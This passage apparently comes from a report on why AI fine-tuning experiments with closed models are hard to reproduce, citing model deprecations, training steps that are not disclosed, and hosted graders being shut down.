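Cost limits how many models researchers can train through a paid service. *Connecting the Dots* used 24 GPT-3.5 models but only eight GPT-4 models for the coins, and no GPT-4 models for the functions. It also used a different version of GPT-3.5 for each of the coins, cities and functions tasks, so differences between those tasks may partly reflect the change of version.

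Undisclosed training methods make odd results harder to explain. The researchers couldn't tell why their models learned exaggerated coin biases. They suggested that earlier training on human feedback might be responsible, or that OpenAI's fine-tuning service might include a hidden step that usually helps but distorts probabilities in this case. More runs on the same service wouldn't show which explanation is right, since any such step would be part of every run.

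The experiment is becoming impossible to repeat. According to *Deprecation notice*, a post on OpenAI's developer forum, the October 2026 shutdowns included the GPT-4 version used for the coins, so nobody can add a ninth fine-tuned model to the original eight. Until fine-tuning closes in January, current customers can train extra copies of models that are still available. *OpenAI’s self-serve fine-tuning availability*, another forum post, quotes the company as saying that existing fine-tuned models will keep working until it retires the model they were built on.

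Microsoft offered fine-tuning for longer on GPT-4o, the model used in the random-preference experiment. But new customers had to start by 31 March 2026, and Microsoft guaranteed training only until the end of that September. It plans to retire the deployed models on 31 March 2027.

Graders can also become unavailable, and OpenAI scheduled its hosted evaluation tools, including their graders, to shut down on 30 November 2026. If researchers publish every raw answer along with the scores, others can still regrade the answers and redo the statistics. Blandfort and Pawar, who used several closed models, released their measurements for this reason and treat them as the reference for their published numbers. But saved answers can't show how a withdrawn model would respond to a new control question or how much another training run would have differed.
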